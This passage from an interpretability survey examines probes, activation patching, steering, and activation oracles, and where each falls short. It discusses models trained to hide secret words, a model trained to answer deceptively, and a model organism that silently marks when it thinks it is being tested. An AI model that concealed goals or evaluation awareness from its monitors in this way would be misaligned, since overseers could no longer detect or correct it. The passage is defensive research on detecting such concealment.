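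They also tried two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. (In the heartbeat example this direction is $(1,0)$, so one subtraction removes $s$ completely.) LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property afterwards. For grammatical roles, each method removed 41 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while removing 41 random directions left it at about 94%. So BERT seems to use grammatical roles, but far less than the fall to 7% suggested. The gap between 79.5% and 86.8% also shows how much the size of the effect depends on the method.

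Even a precise removal also removes anything that correlates with the property in the data. If true statements about cities are also the familiar ones, removing truth removes familiarity too, and a change in behaviour could come from the loss of either.

An intervention can also have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small language model at a stage of training when it did worse than chance at choosing the right name in a sentence. One possible cause was a direction that showed whether a name had appeared before. If it caused the errors, subtracting it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. The direction was easy to decode and affected the answers, but it did not cause the errors.

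Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used removal to test a truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into latents. They ranked the latents by how closely they lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 in each ranking had only 12 latents in common. Removing 16 latents that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing 54 latents that ranked high in both flipped 27%.

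Some of that advantage comes from the selection method, because the researchers chose the shared latents partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Most of what the probe weights heavily has little effect on the answer, which is a more useful finding than the gap. Removing the latents also did not make the model honest. On 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of whether the statements were true.

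### Replacing an activation

Removal tests whether the model needs some information. Activation patching, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. For the truth probe, a researcher would save the activation at the full stop of "The city of Paris is in France", then ask the model whether Paris is in Peru and put the saved activation in place of the one at that statement's full stop. If the answer changes to "true", the activation contained enough to change it. But it also contained traces of the word "France". To isolate truth, the researcher can replace only the part along a truth direction $u$ of length 1,

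$$h' = h + \big(u \cdot (h_{\text{new}} - h)\big)\, u .$$

This more precise version can mislead, as an activation of just two numbers shows. The first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 on real text, but raising it would make the model answer "true". A direction that weights both numbers equally separates true from false perfectly. Patching a false statement $(-1,0)$ with a true one $(1,0)$ along this direction produces $(0,1)$. The answer changes to "true", but only because the patch raised the second number, which never happens on real text. Replacing the whole activation would have produced $(1,0)$ and left the answer unchanged, so comparing the two kinds of replacement is a useful check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this illusion among the known failures of causal methods.

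Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two routes through the network can each produce the answer, blocking one has no effect, and a researcher may conclude that the blocked route does nothing. Researchers call this the hydra effect. Blocking several routes at once can reveal the redundancy, but the more a researcher blocks, the harder it is to rule out general damage to the network as the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that redundancy allows several incompatible explanations to pass the same causal tests, and recommends a wider range of targeted interventions.

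### Steering with an edited description

Natural language autoencoders allow an intervention in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether the model was planning the rhyme, they took these steps:

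1. Edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Have the reconstructor turn the original and the edited description into activations, and take the difference $\Delta$.
3. Add $\Delta$ to the model's activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen strength.

The edit worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost in an imperfect reconstruction.

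The successes may have a simpler explanation: the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering direction that made odd answers more common than a random direction did. Neither word is a number, so the edit can't have promoted the answer directly.

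Both experiments show that the reconstructor maps words to directions that affect the model in a sensible way. They are weaker evidence that the original description was right. A researcher could probably get a similar direction by writing both descriptions by hand, without using the verbalizer. Editing one of the description's many false claims might steer the model just as well.

### Models with a known secret

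To test the reading itself, researchers need to know the correct answer, and one way to do so is to train the answer into the model. The most widely used models of this kind play a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word but never say it. The original set has 20 copies of one model, each with its own word. In other models, the secret is the user's gender or a coded instruction. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For one of the three kinds of secret, however, having the model continue a text such as "The secret is" worked better than reading its activations.

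Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used such models to test whether an oracle's confidence matches how often it is right. Each oracle answered 6,000 questions about 20 secret words. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in twenty. Recovering the model's input text from the activations wouldn't help either, because the secret word is not in that text. The researchers compared free answers with a forced choice, in which they calculated the oracle's probability for each of the 20 words and took the most probable word as its answer.

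The last three columns show how well three measures of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly.

| Oracle for | Free answers right (%) | Forced choices right (%) | Confidence the oracle states | Agreement among 20 samples | Probability in the forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 65 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 53 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
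| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 59 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43 | 55 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

All four oracles scored far above 5%, so they read something from the activations. Most wrong free answers named none of the 20 words and were often generic, such as "secret" or "password". On those questions, the oracles still picked the right word in the forced choice a third to a half of the time, so they had extracted more information than their free answers showed.

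The oracles' own confidence ratings were useless. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong than when it was right. For free-form answers, agreement among 20 samples was the most reliable measure of confidence. Adjusting how randomly the oracle samples can calibrate this measure, so that answers with 80% agreement are right about 80% of the time. Five known secrets were enough to do this.

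These methods depend on information that a real investigation often lacks. Someone looking for an unknown goal has no list of 20 candidates. The researchers also used the known answers to choose the layer for three of the four oracles. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% at three-quarters of the depth but 6% at half the depth, and without known answers nobody could have known which layer to trust. Agreement may also be less reliable on ordinary questions, where the prior alone can produce it.

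### Secrets that an oracle learns to ignore

An oracle trained on a particular model's activations should be better at reading that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports the opposite. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained oracles on the activations of each copy. On the copies that gave hints and had no ordinary chat in their training, the results were:

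| Oracle trained on | Secret word named (%) |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94 |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71 |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35 |

A linear probe could still read the word from the oracle's own activations, but the later layers didn't turn it into an answer. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon".

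A plausible explanation is that the secret word was present in all the oracle's training activations but was never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The effect was smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret, but these copies were also harder for every oracle to read. All of these results come from one base model, but they are reason enough to train an oracle on the original model rather than on the suspect one.

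### Whether a hint caused an answer

Researchers can also obtain a known answer without retraining the model, by running it again with one thing changed. Denamganaï used this to determine whether a hint had caused a model's answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered B to a multiple-choice question. When the prompt added that a professor favoured D, the model answered D, so the hint had changed its answer. When the professor favoured B instead, the model still answered B, so the hint had made no difference. In both cases the model gave the answer the hint recommended, so they can be told apart only by using the run without a hint, which the methods being tested did not receive.

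In this experiment, hints that changed the model's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the other hints pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. Someone who knew the correct answers could therefore still score 0.82 without any information about the model. To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also scored the methods on only the questions where every hint pointed to a wrong option.

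A linear probe on the activation just before the answer separated the two cases with scores of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma-3-12B. On questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, where knowing the answers can't help, the probe scored 0.84, although the small number of questions left an uncertainty range of 0.67 to 0.96. The autoencoders' descriptions of the same activations hardly helped. No method that read them gained more than 8% over its floor, and none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The logit lens and an Activation Oracle did no better.

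The descriptions also left out the hint altogether, including which kind it was, even though this is written in the prompt. The result therefore doesn't show a special difficulty with causes. Denamganaï read only one token, chosen because the probe worked best there for Qwen. Descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint.

Comparing runs with and without the hint establishes what caused the answer. The probe's success shows only that the activation contains information about that cause. This information might be a conflict between the hinted answer and the one the model would otherwise have given, rather than anything like knowledge of why the model answered as it did.

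### From planted answers to beliefs and plans

A secret word is an unusually easy target because extra training put it in the model and it is the same in every conversation. Narrow training can leave a strong trace in all of a model's activations, which is why the training data for the secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues tested was 90% ordinary chat. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even from unrelated conversations. But the probes' training and test data came from the same copies of the model, so the probes may only have recognised the copy.

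A belief that changes from one prompt to the next is harder to plant. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its reply whenever it judged that someone was testing it, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using tools built on the original model. At the best position, just before the reasoning began, the best probe had a median score of 0.66 across four datasets, where guessing scores 0.5. The best oracle reading scored 0.63, and the best reading from the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that allows for the average effect of later layers, scored 0.72. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many readings after seeing the results.

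Errors in the label could partly explain the low scores. The sign almost vanished when the instructions stated that the conversation was not a test, so it depends on something like a judgement about testing. Without that statement, however, the model marked 99.7% of questions from the exam MMLU and only 5% of those from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The sign mostly followed exam-like questions, while several of the tools were meant to detect evaluation in general. Planted labels can also be wrong in other ways. Denamganaï cites work in which many models trained to lie could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said.

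Researchers can check their readings of some plans that arise in ordinary training, such as the plan to end a line with "rabbit", because the model soon carries them out. If the model abandons or conceals a plan, they have nothing to compare the reading with, and running the model again doesn't show what it had planned the first time.

Researchers could detect the blind spots because they had an oracle trained on the original model, before anyone had planted the word. If a trait arises during a model's main training, there may be no such original. The trait could be present in all the activations an oracle is trained on, as the secret word was for the oracles that failed to report it. Nobody has tested whether oracles miss such traits. A partial test would be to train one oracle on an early checkpoint and another on the finished model, then see whether the first reports anything the second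 omits.
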